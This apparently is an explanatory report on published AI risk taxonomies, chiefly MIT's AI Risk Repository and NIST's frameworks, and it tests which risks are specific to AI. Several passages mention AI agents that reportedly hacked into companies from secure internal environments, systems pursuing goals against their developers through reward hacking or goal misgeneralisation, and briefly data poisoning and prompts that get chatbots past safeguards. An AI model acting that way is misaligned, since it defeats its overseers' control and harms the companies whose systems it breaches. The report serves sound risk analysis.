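# AI-specific hazards and generic technology risks in published AI risk taxonomies

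## What AI risk taxonomies contain and how they are built

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories. Companies, governments and academic groups have published dozens of them, nearly all since 2020, as checklists for people who build, buy or regulate AI systems. Some cover only one kind of system, such as chatbots, while others cover dangers ranging from cheating on coursework to engineered pandemics. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 of these taxonomies into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

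One of its categories is fraud. For example, a swindler might train a model on recordings of a man's voice, then use it to call his mother and ask for money. Another category is an AI system that pursues its own goals against the wishes of its developers or users. This can happen without anyone intending harm, when developers train a system for one purpose and it works towards another. Something at least close to this has already happened. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

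The impersonation fraud could happen without AI, though more slowly, because a good mimic could attempt it by telephone. At first sight, the runaway system has no equivalent without AI, but companies also drift from their founders' purposes, so the comparison needs care. Both dangers appear on the same list in the same format, with nothing to mark this difference.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible damage, and a harm is the damage itself. A risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a voice-cloning tool in a scammer's hands is a hazard, and the savings a mother loses to a call in her child's cloned voice are a harm. The size of the risk depends on how often such calls succeed and how much they cost the victims.

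Different hazards can cause the same harm. A swindler could empty a bank account, and so could an AI agent that misuses its access to the account. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists only harms. It has 13 types, including financial loss and physical harm, and a language model rates reported incidents on each type from negligible to catastrophic. These ratings are useful for measuring what happened, but they can't show which hazard caused it.

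Slattery and colleagues use "risk" more loosely. They follow the Society for Risk Analysis and define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. "Associated with" covers dangers that AI creates, dangers it makes worse, and dangers common to any large industry. Their database also has no figures for likelihood or severity, as they acknowledge, so most of its entries are hazards and harms under the stricter definitions above.

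### Systems that learn and systems that act

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers make them using deep learning. Developers set up layers of simple connected units and feed in examples, rather than writing instructions for the task. Whenever the network's output misses the training objective, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights. After enough adjustments, the network does well on the examples and often on new material that resembles them. In an image model, early layers come to detect edges and later layers come to detect faces, without a programmer describing a face. Similarly, a model that has processed enough Romantic poetry can write more of it without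 being given rules about metre.

Developers choose a model's training data and objective, and they can test the result, but they don't write out its behaviour as code. When a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can look for the faulty line. A trained model has no such line to find, only an enormous number of weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

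The same report describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training and which chooses and carries out actions towards an outcome. Claude Code, which writes and runs software for its users, is an example. The definition excludes thermostats, which have learned nothing, and programs that label photographs, which do not act.

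The runaway system described at the start of this section is a learned agent, and Slattery and colleagues identify two ways training can produce such a system. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behaviour in new conditions.

### How the MIT team collected its risks

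On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for work that combined a term for AI with words such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what they had missed. They found 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that chose the next record to show based on their earlier decisions. They stopped when the software no longer found relevant records, leaving 9,343 unscreened. They then reviewed 91 full texts and, with the documents found through citations and experts, ended with 43 documents.

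The collection has since grown from about 770 entries in its first version (August 2024) to over 1,700 in its fourth (December 2025), according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Experts and members of the public proposed another 122 documents up to December 2025, and the team accepted 31. The journal *Patterns* published the full account in 2026, with a count of 1,725 entries.

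That number counts database entries, and the way they were collected and coded limits what it can show. The team included only English-language documents that proposed their own broad classification, and left out those confined to one sector or one type of risk. The extractors copied each category and subcategory in its original wording, so if twenty frameworks each have a heading for privacy, the database gains twenty entries. A large share of entries therefore shows that taxonomies often include a subject, but doesn't measure how often accidents happen. A single reviewer coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

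Taxonomies still solve a real problem, because authors use the same word for different dangers and different words for the same danger. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread deployment across society, and they note that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

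### The Causal Taxonomy

Some of the collected frameworks covered how dangers arise, and others covered what they do. Slattery and colleagues concluded that one scheme could not cover both, so they made two. They started each one from an existing taxonomy and tried to fit a sample of entries into it. Where entries did not fit, they changed the categories, and they repeated this until the categories were stable.

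The Causal Taxonomy has three factors:

- **Entity:** whether the risk results from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, meaning the point at which end users have the product.

Each factor has a third level, "Other", for mixed or unclear cases. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under human, intentional and post-deployment. Bias in a deployed hiring model caused by gaps in its data would usually fall under AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The coders classified each risk as its source presented it. Across the database, they attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans.

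The team renamed the first factor twice. They started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which separated external causes of danger, such as a designer's malice or mistake, from causes inside the AI system. The coders found "cause" too broad to apply, because it seemed to include intent and timing, and replaced it with "actor". An outside expert then objected that "actor" did not distinguish AI agents from AI tools, since people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity", which met the objection to the name, but the finished taxonomy still has no separate levels for an AI system that someone uses and an AI system that acts by itself.

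### The Domain Taxonomy

The second scheme sorts risks by subject. It started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The most common entries that did not fit these areas concerned failures of the AI systems themselves, so the team added a seventh domain for them and new subdomains elsewhere. The final scheme has 24 subdomains, which the table lists in shortened wording.

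| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair treatment and false portrayal of groups; 1.2 Toxic content; 1.3 Systems that work worse for some groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Leaked or inferred private information; 2.2 Attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses that allow them |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading output; 3.2 Polluted information and the loss of a shared reality |
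| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Mass disinformation, surveillance and influence; 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 Fraud, scams and manipulation of chosen victims |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Excessive trust and unsafe use; 5.2 People losing control over their own decisions |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits; 6.2 Greater inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 Human work losing economic and cultural value; 6.4 Races between developers or states; 6.5 Failures of governance; 6.6 Environmental harm |
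| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI systems with goals of their own that conflict with human ones; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 Lack of transparency; 7.5 Welfare and rights of AI systems; 7.6 Interactions among several AI agents |

(The numbers above follow the *Patterns* paper. On the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3.)

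The domains mix harms, such as environmental damage, with hazards, such as a lack of transparency, which may or may not lead to harm. The domains also overlap, since AI-written disinformation could go under misinformation or misuse, and the coders had to pick the single best fit.

Domain 7 includes some risks that are not specific to AI. Subdomain 7.3, for example, covers undetected bugs and design oversights, which also occur in software that doesn't use machine learning.

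### Caused by AI and specific to AI

Neither taxonomy records whether a risk needs AI to exist. The entity factor separates risks that AI systems cause from risks that humans cause, but being caused by AI is different from being specific to AI. Two subdomains show how much these properties can differ.

Slattery and colleagues' coders attributed 46% of the environmental entries to AI systems and 29% to humans. The entries concern electricity, cooling water and the metals in computer hardware. A data centre with the same machines would also need all of these to stream films. The attribution to AI systems reflects the phrasing of the original frameworks, where a sentence such as "generative models require vast amounts of energy" has the model as its subject, rather than any decision by a model to use power.

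Attacks on AI systems show the opposite pattern, with 78% coded as human and 5% as AI. This coding is right, because people carry out the attacks, but many of the attacks would have no target if nobody trained models. For example, an attacker can add corrupted examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, or write a request that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. The subdomain also includes weaknesses in chips and software libraries that any computer system might have. Still, poisoned training data has a far stronger claim to being an AI-specific danger than a data centre's water use, and sorting risks by the entity factor would rank the two in the wrong order.

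The most promising combination of factors for identifying AI-specific hazards is AI with intentional, meaning that an AI system brings about an outcome it was pursuing. About half of the entries on AI systems with goals of their own (51%) have this coding, and almost none of those on fraud or environmental harm do. AI with unintentional is less useful because it covers 36% of the environmental entries and 50% of those on lack of capability or robustness, a subdomain that includes the failure of a trained model in conditions its training data never covered. A filter can't use this pairing to exclude electricity use without also excluding such model failures.

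Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it drops the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It still covers scams and effects on jobs. An old crime counts as an emerging risk if a new model makes it easier to commit.

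### Who should act, and in what order

The omission matters because people use taxonomies to assign work, not only as reference lists. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues over 2,200 proposed measures, coded by who should carry them out, at what stage and against which AI risk. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have matched over 1,000 laws and other governance documents to such taxonomies.

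Different organizations can address the two dangers described at the start. Police forces, banks and telephone companies already deal with impostors. A bank that calls the customer back on a known number before releasing a large sum stops both cloned voices and human mimics. These institutions can't do anything about a goal that a model picked up in training, but the developer can, because it has the weights, the training data and the means to retrain the model.

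Regulators can also choose the wrong measures in this way. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the Causal Taxonomy to target regulation, with training requirements for risks that humans cause and technical standards for risks that AI systems cause. Because humans cause attacks on AI systems, regulators following this rule would respond to them by requiring staff training. Training may help a little, but a chatbot that a stranger can talk out of its safeguards has a technical fault, so the remedy has to be largely technical too.

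The most contentious part is deciding which risks to address first. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that naming risks is a human choice that affects which harms get attention, which ones wait, and who answers for them. They object to treating risk as an objective property of models, because doing so favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedy. Their concern applies to any attempt to single out AI-specific risks, since readers may wrongly take "AI-specific" to mean "more important". Fraud using a cloned voice, for example, is a very old kind of crime, but a government could reasonably decide to deal with it first.

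## Three ways a risk can relate to AI: generic, amplified or specific

A company that doesn't check its suppliers takes much the same risk whether it is buying brake pads or AI models. A swindler with a voice-cloning tool commits an old crime with less effort. A model that picks up the wrong goal in training, however, goes wrong in a way that brake pads and telephones can't. These examples illustrate three classes of risk:

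- A generic risk keeps its description and its mechanism when something else takes the place of AI, and AI adds little to it.
- An amplified risk has a familiar mechanism that AI makes cheaper, faster, larger or easier to cause.
- An AI-specific risk has a mechanism that needs a property of learned agents that the comparators lack.

The mechanism is the series of steps from a hazard to a harm. The comparators are non-AI things that might fit the same description: software and the internet, biotechnology, and corporations. Like AI, software is fast and easy to copy, biotechnology can cause harm on a huge scale, and corporations pursue goals that no single person may have chosen. "Software" here means programs that people write line by line, because AI would otherwise count as software. The classes are a proposal, and some of the verdicts below are open to dispute.

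### The substitution test

The test for telling the classes apart has four steps:

1. Take the category's description from the taxonomy, and write out the mechanism if the description omits it.
2. Replace "AI" with one of the comparators, changing only the grammar.
3. Check whether the sentence is still true.
4. If it is, go through the mechanism and check whether each step still happens in the same way.

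The last three steps are then repeated for each comparator. If any comparator passes both checks, the risk is generic or amplified, depending on how much AI changes its cost, speed, size or difficulty. If none passes and the mismatch comes from a property of learned agents, the risk is AI-specific. If the mismatch comes from something else, the comparators were probably poorly chosen.

Slattery and colleagues describe their fraud category as using AI systems "to gain a personal advantage over others" through scams, blackmail and similar methods. This description would still be true if "the internet" replaced "AI systems". With or without AI, a stranger pretends to be someone the victim trusts, and the victim sends money. AI amplifies the risk because it lets a scammer impersonate people without a talent for mimicry and make many calls at once.

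The fourth step matters most for AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. A test of wording alone would miss what is specific to AI here, because "a corporation pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" could describe a tobacco company. But a company gets its goals from its owners, its managers and the way it pays them, while a model gets them from an algorithm that adjusts weights. The mechanisms differ from the start, so the risk is provisionally AI-specific.

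Some categories need splitting before anyone can test them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) partly matches MIT's category on conflicting goals to "Runaway Autonomous Agent Actions and Infinite Loops", a category from a taxonomy drawn from Reddit. An agent that works around its user's instructions may have learned to do so, but a program stuck in a loop may just have an ordinary bug that payroll software can also have.

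### Choosing what to compare AI with

The closest published precedent for these classes is *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It compares each of 321 incidents from a public database of AI controversies with a classification of privacy risks that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, before modern AI was common in products. In the paper's terms, AI creates a risk when its capabilities or requirements are "fundamental enablers" of the risk, as with deepfake pornography. AI exacerbates a risk when these aren't the root cause but increase the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise, AI has not meaningfully changed the risk.

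Lee and colleagues found that AI had created or exacerbated the risk in 298 of the incidents, or 93%. This figure is less striking because it combines created and exacerbated risks, and because the sample was limited to products described as using AI or similar algorithms. Two coders working separately agreed closely on which type of privacy risk an incident involved, but they decided what AI had contributed by discussing each incident together, so it is not known whether other people would judge AI's contribution the same way.

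IBM's *AI risk atlas* has three similar tags but a different baseline. It calls a risk traditional if it also applies to older AI models, amplified if generative AI makes it worse, and specific if it is new with generative AI. Data poisoning is therefore traditional, and spreading disinformation is specific. If the baseline were technology without AI, data poisoning would no longer be traditional, because systems without AI have no training data to poison, and disinformation would no longer be specific, because it is far older than computers. IBM's baseline suits a company that is replacing an older model with a chatbot, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether AI needs its own laws.

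The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not separate the classes in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its 2023 framework for managing AI risks. The profile gives one list of 12 risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. Six of the 12 definitions begin with "eased" or "lowered", including those for weapons information, cyberattacks and abusive images. People could already do what AI makes easier, so most of what these six cover is amplified. How much easier AI makes it is a question of marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools and sources make possible.

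### Cause, harm and remedy

A risk can be specific to AI in its cause, its harm or its remedy, but not necessarily in all three. Discrimination is a strong example. Whether a risk is classed as generic, amplified or specific depends on its cause, because the definitions are based on the mechanism. But anyone who wants to reduce the risk also needs to know whether its harm and remedy are specific to AI.

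Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions. If its managers preferred men, the model will tend to favour whatever the men's applications had in common, such as certain hobbies, even if the employer removes applicants' sex from the data. The prejudice comes from the managers, but training turns their decisions into a rule that nobody wrote, a step that does not occur in software written line by line.

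Biotechnology offers a closer match. A drug company that tests a dose mainly on men may choose one that suits women badly, much as biased training data lead to unequal performance in Slattery and colleagues' description. But the company's data mislead the people who choose the dose, while a model's data shape its behaviour directly, so part of the cause is AI-specific. The category as a whole is still better described as amplified, because employers have always been able to discriminate and the model learned to do so from them.

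Bias does more harm when many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same errors. NIST warns of such "algorithmic monocultures". An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another firm, but applying elsewhere is little help to someone rejected by a biased model if the other firms use it too.

Discrimination in hiring predates AI, and a woman who is denied a job because of her sex suffers the same wrong whether a manager or a model rejected her. It is harder to say how much of this harm AI adds. NIST notes that any claim of harm assumes a baseline, and that people disagree about the right one when the harm is a gap between groups. It therefore uses examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system. A model that discriminates less than the managers it replaced would not qualify, even though the women it unfairly rejects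 are still wronged.

The remedy combines existing law with model testing. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, even when a computer makes the decision. But violations are difficult to prove or prevent when the decision rule is spread across a model's weights. Testers can look for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and by comparing error rates between groups. Researchers have long sent such pairs to human employers, but testers can run thousands of pairs through a model in an afternoon, and the developer can retrain the model if it fails.

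Few harms are themselves specific to AI. The most plausible candidate is the suffering of AI systems, if they can suffer, because the victims would not exist without AI. When a rogue AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems, the cause is specific to AI, but a human hacker could do the same kind of harm.

### Descriptions that fit everything or only AI

Anyone can get the result they want from the substitution test by choosing how to word the risk. "A technology harms people who never agreed to it" fits AI, dams and cigarettes. "A neural network produces false text" fits only AI because it names the technology, but the problem it describes may be an old one.

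Philosophers had a similar dispute about computers in the 1990s. Maner (1999), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, argued that some moral problems exist only because of computers. He counted a problem as unique if he could find no "satisfactory" analogy without a computer. A satisfactory analogy had to involve another machine, and people's moral intuitions about it had to carry over readily to the computer case.

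One of Maner's cases was a hospital in Washington, D.C., whose computer system counted the days since 1 January 1900. The counter could go no higher than 32,767, and when it reached that limit on 19 September 1989, the whole system broke down. Maner rejected a comparison with a car's odometer, which also returns to zero when it runs out of digits, because the car's engine and brakes keep working.

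The result depends on how much of the story the description includes. The odometer matches if the problem is that a counter ran out of room, and a snapped timing belt in the car's engine matches if the problem is that one small part stopped an entire system. The computer has no equivalent only when the description includes both details.

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, replied that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique. They added that defending uniqueness by making the cases more and more specific would be "safe but uninteresting", because no evidence could count against it.

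Their objection rules out details added just to win the argument, but some details are necessary. A reasonable rule is to include a detail only if it affects how the harm happens or what would prevent it. Both of Maner's details meet this rule, because engineers could have prevented the breakdown by using a larger counter or by making the rest of the system less dependent on it. The term "neural network" meets the rule only when it is more than a label, as when a description explains that a language model produces falsehoods because it predicts likely words. Fact-checking rules written for reporters would not correct that.

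### Differences of scale and differences of kind

Another difficulty is that a large enough change in scale can look like a change in kind. Maner imagined a bank programmer who steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and makes $6,000 a year. A clerk with a ledger could not profit from this, because moving half a cent by hand costs more than half a cent. Maner concluded that computers had made a new kind of stealing possible, but it would be just as natural to call it embezzlement at a lower cost.

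Johnson's *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* distinguishes actions that computers make possible from those they make easier. Nobody could launch a computer virus before computers existed. Shops could always have recorded every sale at great expense, and computers made it practical.

This distinction is hard to apply consistently. Lee and colleagues treat larger scale as exacerbating the risk of surveillance but as creating new risks of identification, although people could already tag faces in photographs by hand. They also use recognising people in low-quality images as an example of an exacerbated risk in their definitions and of a newly created one in their results.

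Long before large language models, Maner listed speed, cheapness and perfect copying as unique properties of computers. Ordinary software has all three, so they can't make a risk AI-specific by themselves. AI extends them to tasks that used to need human judgement, such as recognising a blurred face or writing a letter to suit its reader.

Automating judgement can remove a protection that nobody designed. People in a crowd used to be largely anonymous because no police force could afford to compare every face with every photograph on file. Cameras with face recognition can do this continuously. The risk is amplified, even if the change is enormous, because the mechanism is still matching a face to a record. However, the remedy may have to be new, because a legal or technical limit now has to provide the protection that the cost of labour used to provide.

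An amplified or generic risk can easily be larger than an AI-specific one. The hospital's fault may have been unique to computers, but the staff managed by working manually until the system was running again. If voice cloning raised the number of successful telephone frauds by a tenth, ten out of every eleven would have happened without it. Ranking risks therefore takes evidence, or at least judgements, about likelihood and severity in addition to this classification. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, took its definitions from MIT's taxonomy but had to ask the experts which risks to prioritize.

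### Combinations of familiar properties

Perhaps no single property of AI is new. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, even though their subject is human extinction. They find it hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. Automated planning, learning from feedback and copying software all have long histories, and computers were helping to design new technology, through simulation and computer-aided design, well before language models.

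They also separate abilities that are easy to confuse. A language model can adapt its answers to examples in a conversation, but this isn't training, because its weights don't change. A model can also write a plan without being able to carry it out, which takes tools, permissions and a way to check each result before the next step. A model with read-only access to a database can't delete the records directly, however capable it is. The relevant properties therefore belong to the whole deployed system, and the same model can pose an AI-specific risk in one product and not in another.

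Sienicki and Sienicki describe the difference as "combinatorial". General-purpose AI can connect learned abilities to action across a wide range of tasks. A single system can use retrieved information to support a plan, keep earlier results in memory, and use tools to carry out the next step in the real world. Organisations can then reuse the system widely, which spreads its failures along with its benefits. They add that this does not establish that AI will cause a catastrophe.

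Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, supports the same idea by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing. Each comparison partly fits. Like nuclear technology, AI has both peaceful and destructive uses and could cause irreversible damage. But nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model, like software, spreads cheaply once someone releases its weights. Makrehchi says that the nuclear comparison is about consequences rather than physics, so it passes the third step of the substitution test but not the fourth.

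Makrehchi also argues that no past upheaval was a true singularity, a break so complete that existing laws and institutions stop working. He gives examples from the invention of writing to the internet, and says societies eventually adapted to each. One example is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. Those diseases killed a large part of the indigenous population, so the argument is less reassuring than it seems, because a society can "adapt" in this sense after a disaster for many of its members. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable but leaves room for extreme ones that are not.

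Arguments from combinations can mislead because anything becomes unique if the list of properties is long enough. For example, a toaster may be the only machine that toasts bread, has a blue handle and stands in a particular kitchen. The rule about details helps here too, because it requires each property to contribute to the harm, so that removing it would change what happens.

Suppose thousands of companies tell copies of the same AI agent to delete old customer records, and every copy misreads "old" in the same way. This risk arises because the agent both interprets instructions and can be copied. An employee could misread the instruction too, but thousands of employees would be unlikely to make the identical mistake on the same night. A conventional program could make the identical mistake everywhere, but only because a programmer had already decided what "old" meant. If the agent could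 not interpret instructions, this would be an ordinary software bug, and if it could not be copied, the mistake would affect only one company.

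## Risks that software and the internet already posed

Of the three comparators, software is the closest to AI. AI models run on ordinary computers, usually inside ordinary programs, and most people use them over the internet. When the US Congress told NIST in 2021 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, NIST already had frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. Researchers and companies disagreed about how much an AI framework needed to add to these.

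### The rebuttable presumption

In *Response to "Request for Information"*, Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci (2021) asked NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other digital technologies. A rebuttable presumption is a legal term for an assumption that stands until someone disproves it, so anyone who thinks an AI risk is new would have to show that it is.

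Under the proposal, when AI exposes a gap in existing laws, standards or guidelines, the people responsible should first try to reform them, for AI and other technologies alike. They should write new ones only if reform proves intractable, and these should still fit with the existing ones. Suppose a data breach law covers stolen files but not personal details that a chatbot repeats from its training data. Legislators would try to widen the definition of a breach before drafting a privacy law for AI.

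Grotto and colleagues had three main reasons. First, AI is one kind of digital technology, and for the foreseeable future it will work beside conventional systems or inside them. Second, a new technology doesn't necessarily bring new risks. In Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Grotto points out that credit scoring could harm people because of their race or sex long before lenders used AI. Third, everyone can agree on principles such as privacy and safety, but organizations need practical guidance, and the older frameworks already have some. Their example of what to avoid was the European Union's draft AI Act, which required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" without explaining how. The draft also had no clear connection to Europe's other digital laws.

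The point about credit scoring is the strongest of these because it concerns the risks themselves. A model inside a payment system may fail differently from the rest of the system, so the fact that they work together proves little about whether they pose the same risks. And a law on any subject can be vaguely drafted.

Grotto and colleagues accepted that AI would expose real gaps. If one company owns the training data and another owns the algorithm, it may be unclear who is liable or who should insure against a failure. They called the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions "vexing". They distinguished these problems from existing risks that AI compounds by changing their scale or scope, such as job losses and income inequality. This is close to the distinction between AI-specific and amplified risks.

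Presuming that a risk is not new until someone proves it is works best when waiting for proof does little lasting harm. If a lender's model turns out to discriminate in a new way, a court can order compensation and a regulator can amend the rules. But if the first proof that a risk is new is a disaster, the burden of proof should have been on those who said it was not new.

### NIST's answer

NIST published two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2022 and invited comments. A line in the first draft, reproduced in a mark-up by the consultancy Avanade, stated that many of the activities in managing AI risk are common to other technology. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, urged NIST to keep the new framework coherent with its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. Commenting on the second draft, Amazon Web Services asked for a paragraph beginning "Managing AI risk is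 not unlike managing risk for other types of technology." Researchers at UC Berkeley instead supported NIST's statements in the same section and in Appendix B, which compares AI with traditional software. The final text, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes the risks of AI systems as "in many ways unique".

Appendix B of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (January 2023) lists 14 differences between the risks of AI and those of traditional software. Most of them come from training. The data may not represent the setting in which people use the system, or may go out of date. Intentional or unintentional changes during training may fundamentally alter the system's performance. Large pre-trained models can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Testers may not know what to test, because developers don't control a model's behaviour as they control conventional code.

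Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A payroll program also goes out of date when tax rates change, but an accountant can tell an engineer which rate to correct. If a hospital's model for predicting missed appointments gets worse because the local population has changed, there is no such figure to correct, and the hospital may not notice for months.

Other items are familiar from ordinary software, including the environmental impact of computing and the privacy risk of combining more data. NIST heads the whole list "AI-specific risks that are new or increased", which uses "AI-specific" more broadly than this report does, since an increased risk may be an existing one that AI only amplifies. The list describes systems that learn, and none of its 14 items mentions an AI system taking actions on its own.

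NIST adds that existing frameworks can't adequately manage harmful bias, deal with generative AI or fully cover attacks on machine learning, such as attempts to copy a model by querying it. It still recommends using the cybersecurity and privacy frameworks where they apply. These gaps rebut part of the presumption because they come from how AI systems work. But Grotto and colleagues had expected gaps, and also asked whether reforming the old frameworks could fill them. Appendix B doesn't address that question, because it describes only what those frameworks could do as they stood.

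### Twelve risks of generative AI

The 12 risks in NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, also mix new risks with existing ones that generative AI increases. A footnote suggests grouping them into technical failures, misuse and effects on society, but this grouping doesn't separate new risks from existing ones. Data privacy appears in all three groups.

NIST also limited the profile to risks that already had evidence, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Regli gives a reason for this kind of restraint in *Assessing the Risks of AI*, arguing that dramatic scenarios of human extinction can distract from more likely, mundane harms. The limit was sensible for a checklist that companies would use immediately. However, it also removed many of the risks most likely to be AI-specific, since a system needs considerable ability before it can pursue a goal against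 its developer's wishes. A list limited in this way will resemble older software risks more than a complete list would.

The table applies the substitution test to all 12, using software and the internet as the comparator. The verdicts are not NIST's. (The one on weapons is provisional, because biotechnology is a better comparator for it.)

| Risk in NIST's profile | Version without AI | What AI adds | Class |
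|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons information | Search engines, published research | Explanations for people without training | Amplified |
| Confabulation | False web pages, faulty databases | Falsehoods that no person wrote and no bug caused | AI-specific cause, familiar harm |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Extremist forums | Fast, tailored text | Amplified |
| Data privacy | Data brokers, database leaks | Inferences from scattered facts, repeated training data | Amplified |
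| Environmental impacts | Data centres for streaming films | Much more computing | Amplified |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Credit-scoring formulas | Rules learned from past decisions and shared by many firms | Amplified |
| Human-AI configuration, such as excessive trust | Drivers who follow a satnav into a river | Conversation, and a wider range of tasks | Amplified |
| Information integrity | Hoaxes, spam | Cheaper and more convincing fakes | Amplified |
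| Information security | Hacking tools, flaws in code | Faster attacks, new ways to attack models | Amplified for attacks using AI, often AI-specific for attacks on AI |
| Intellectual property | File sharing | Imitation as well as copying | Amplified |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Image-editing software | Realistic fakes without skill | Amplified |
| Value chain and component integration | Unchecked software libraries | Training data too large for people to vet | Generic |

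AI amplifies nine of the 12 risks. The most debatable classification is that of value chain risk, which comes from the data, models and software that a developer gets from others. NIST considers this risk worse for generative AI because the training data is so large. But programmers also install software libraries without reading the code, so AI probably adds less to this risk than to the others in the table.

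### Privacy, false information and abusive images

NIST's definition of the privacy risk covers leaks, unauthorized use and the identification of anonymous people, and it would apply equally well to a database. The profile warns that a model can infer private facts by combining details from different sources, which a person with a search engine and enough time can also do.

Models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data, even details that appeared in only a few examples. Most of this privacy risk is inherited from earlier software, since databases can also leak personal details. But the usual remedy, deleting the record, doesn't always work for a model. If the model has already memorised a woman's address, deleting the document it came from doesn't remove the address from the model.

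False information online could move markets before generative AI. NIST gives the example of a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely and briefly pushed down share prices. Share prices also fell for a few minutes in 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. In both cases, traders sold in response to a shocking online report before anyone had checked it. However, the hackers had to break into a news agency's account, while making a convincing image requires only a model and a description.

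Abusive images are also an old risk, because people were using image-editing software to put faces onto other people's bodies long before generative AI. Lee and colleagues instead count deepfake pornography among the privacy risks that AI created. The disagreement is about whether AI creates a new risk or enlarges an old one when it lets people without editing skills make these images. NIST reports that the services producing them have moved from niche forums to large automated businesses, which fits better with an old risk growing than with a new one.

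Websites can remove known illegal images, but this older safeguard doesn't stop a model from producing new ones, even if its developer removed all such material from the training data. NIST adds that synthetic images of child abuse can take investigators' time away from finding real victims, even when the images show no real child.

### Confabulation

Confabulation is NIST's term for what most people call hallucination, when a model confidently presents something false. The outcome is not specific to AI, because the internet is also full of confident falsehoods. But people write false web pages by mistake or to deceive, whereas a language model produces both true and false sentences by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data. NIST calls confabulation a "natural result" of this design.

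A summary of a patient's records might include an allergy the patient doesn't have. In a conventional records system, a clerk might have typed it in error, or a bug might have copied it from another patient's file, and someone could trace the mistake and correct it. An AI model may include the allergy simply because medical notes often mention one. It may also add a plausible explanation or a made-up reference, which NIST warns can make people trust the answer more.

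Conventional software can also be wrong without having a bug. A weather program that scientists wrote line by line may forecast sun on a day when it rains. But people know that a forecast is a prediction, and the scientists can examine the assumptions they wrote into the program. A confabulated allergy, by contrast, looks exactly like one that the AI software copied from the records.

The cause is therefore specific to AI, although it requires only a system that has learned, not one that acts. The harm is familiar, since bad records led doctors to prescribe the wrong treatment long before computers. The remedy is partly familiar too. The doctor can check the summary against the original notes, and a designer can make this easier by linking each statement to its source, but developers have no faulty line of code to correct.

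### Software bugs and model weaknesses

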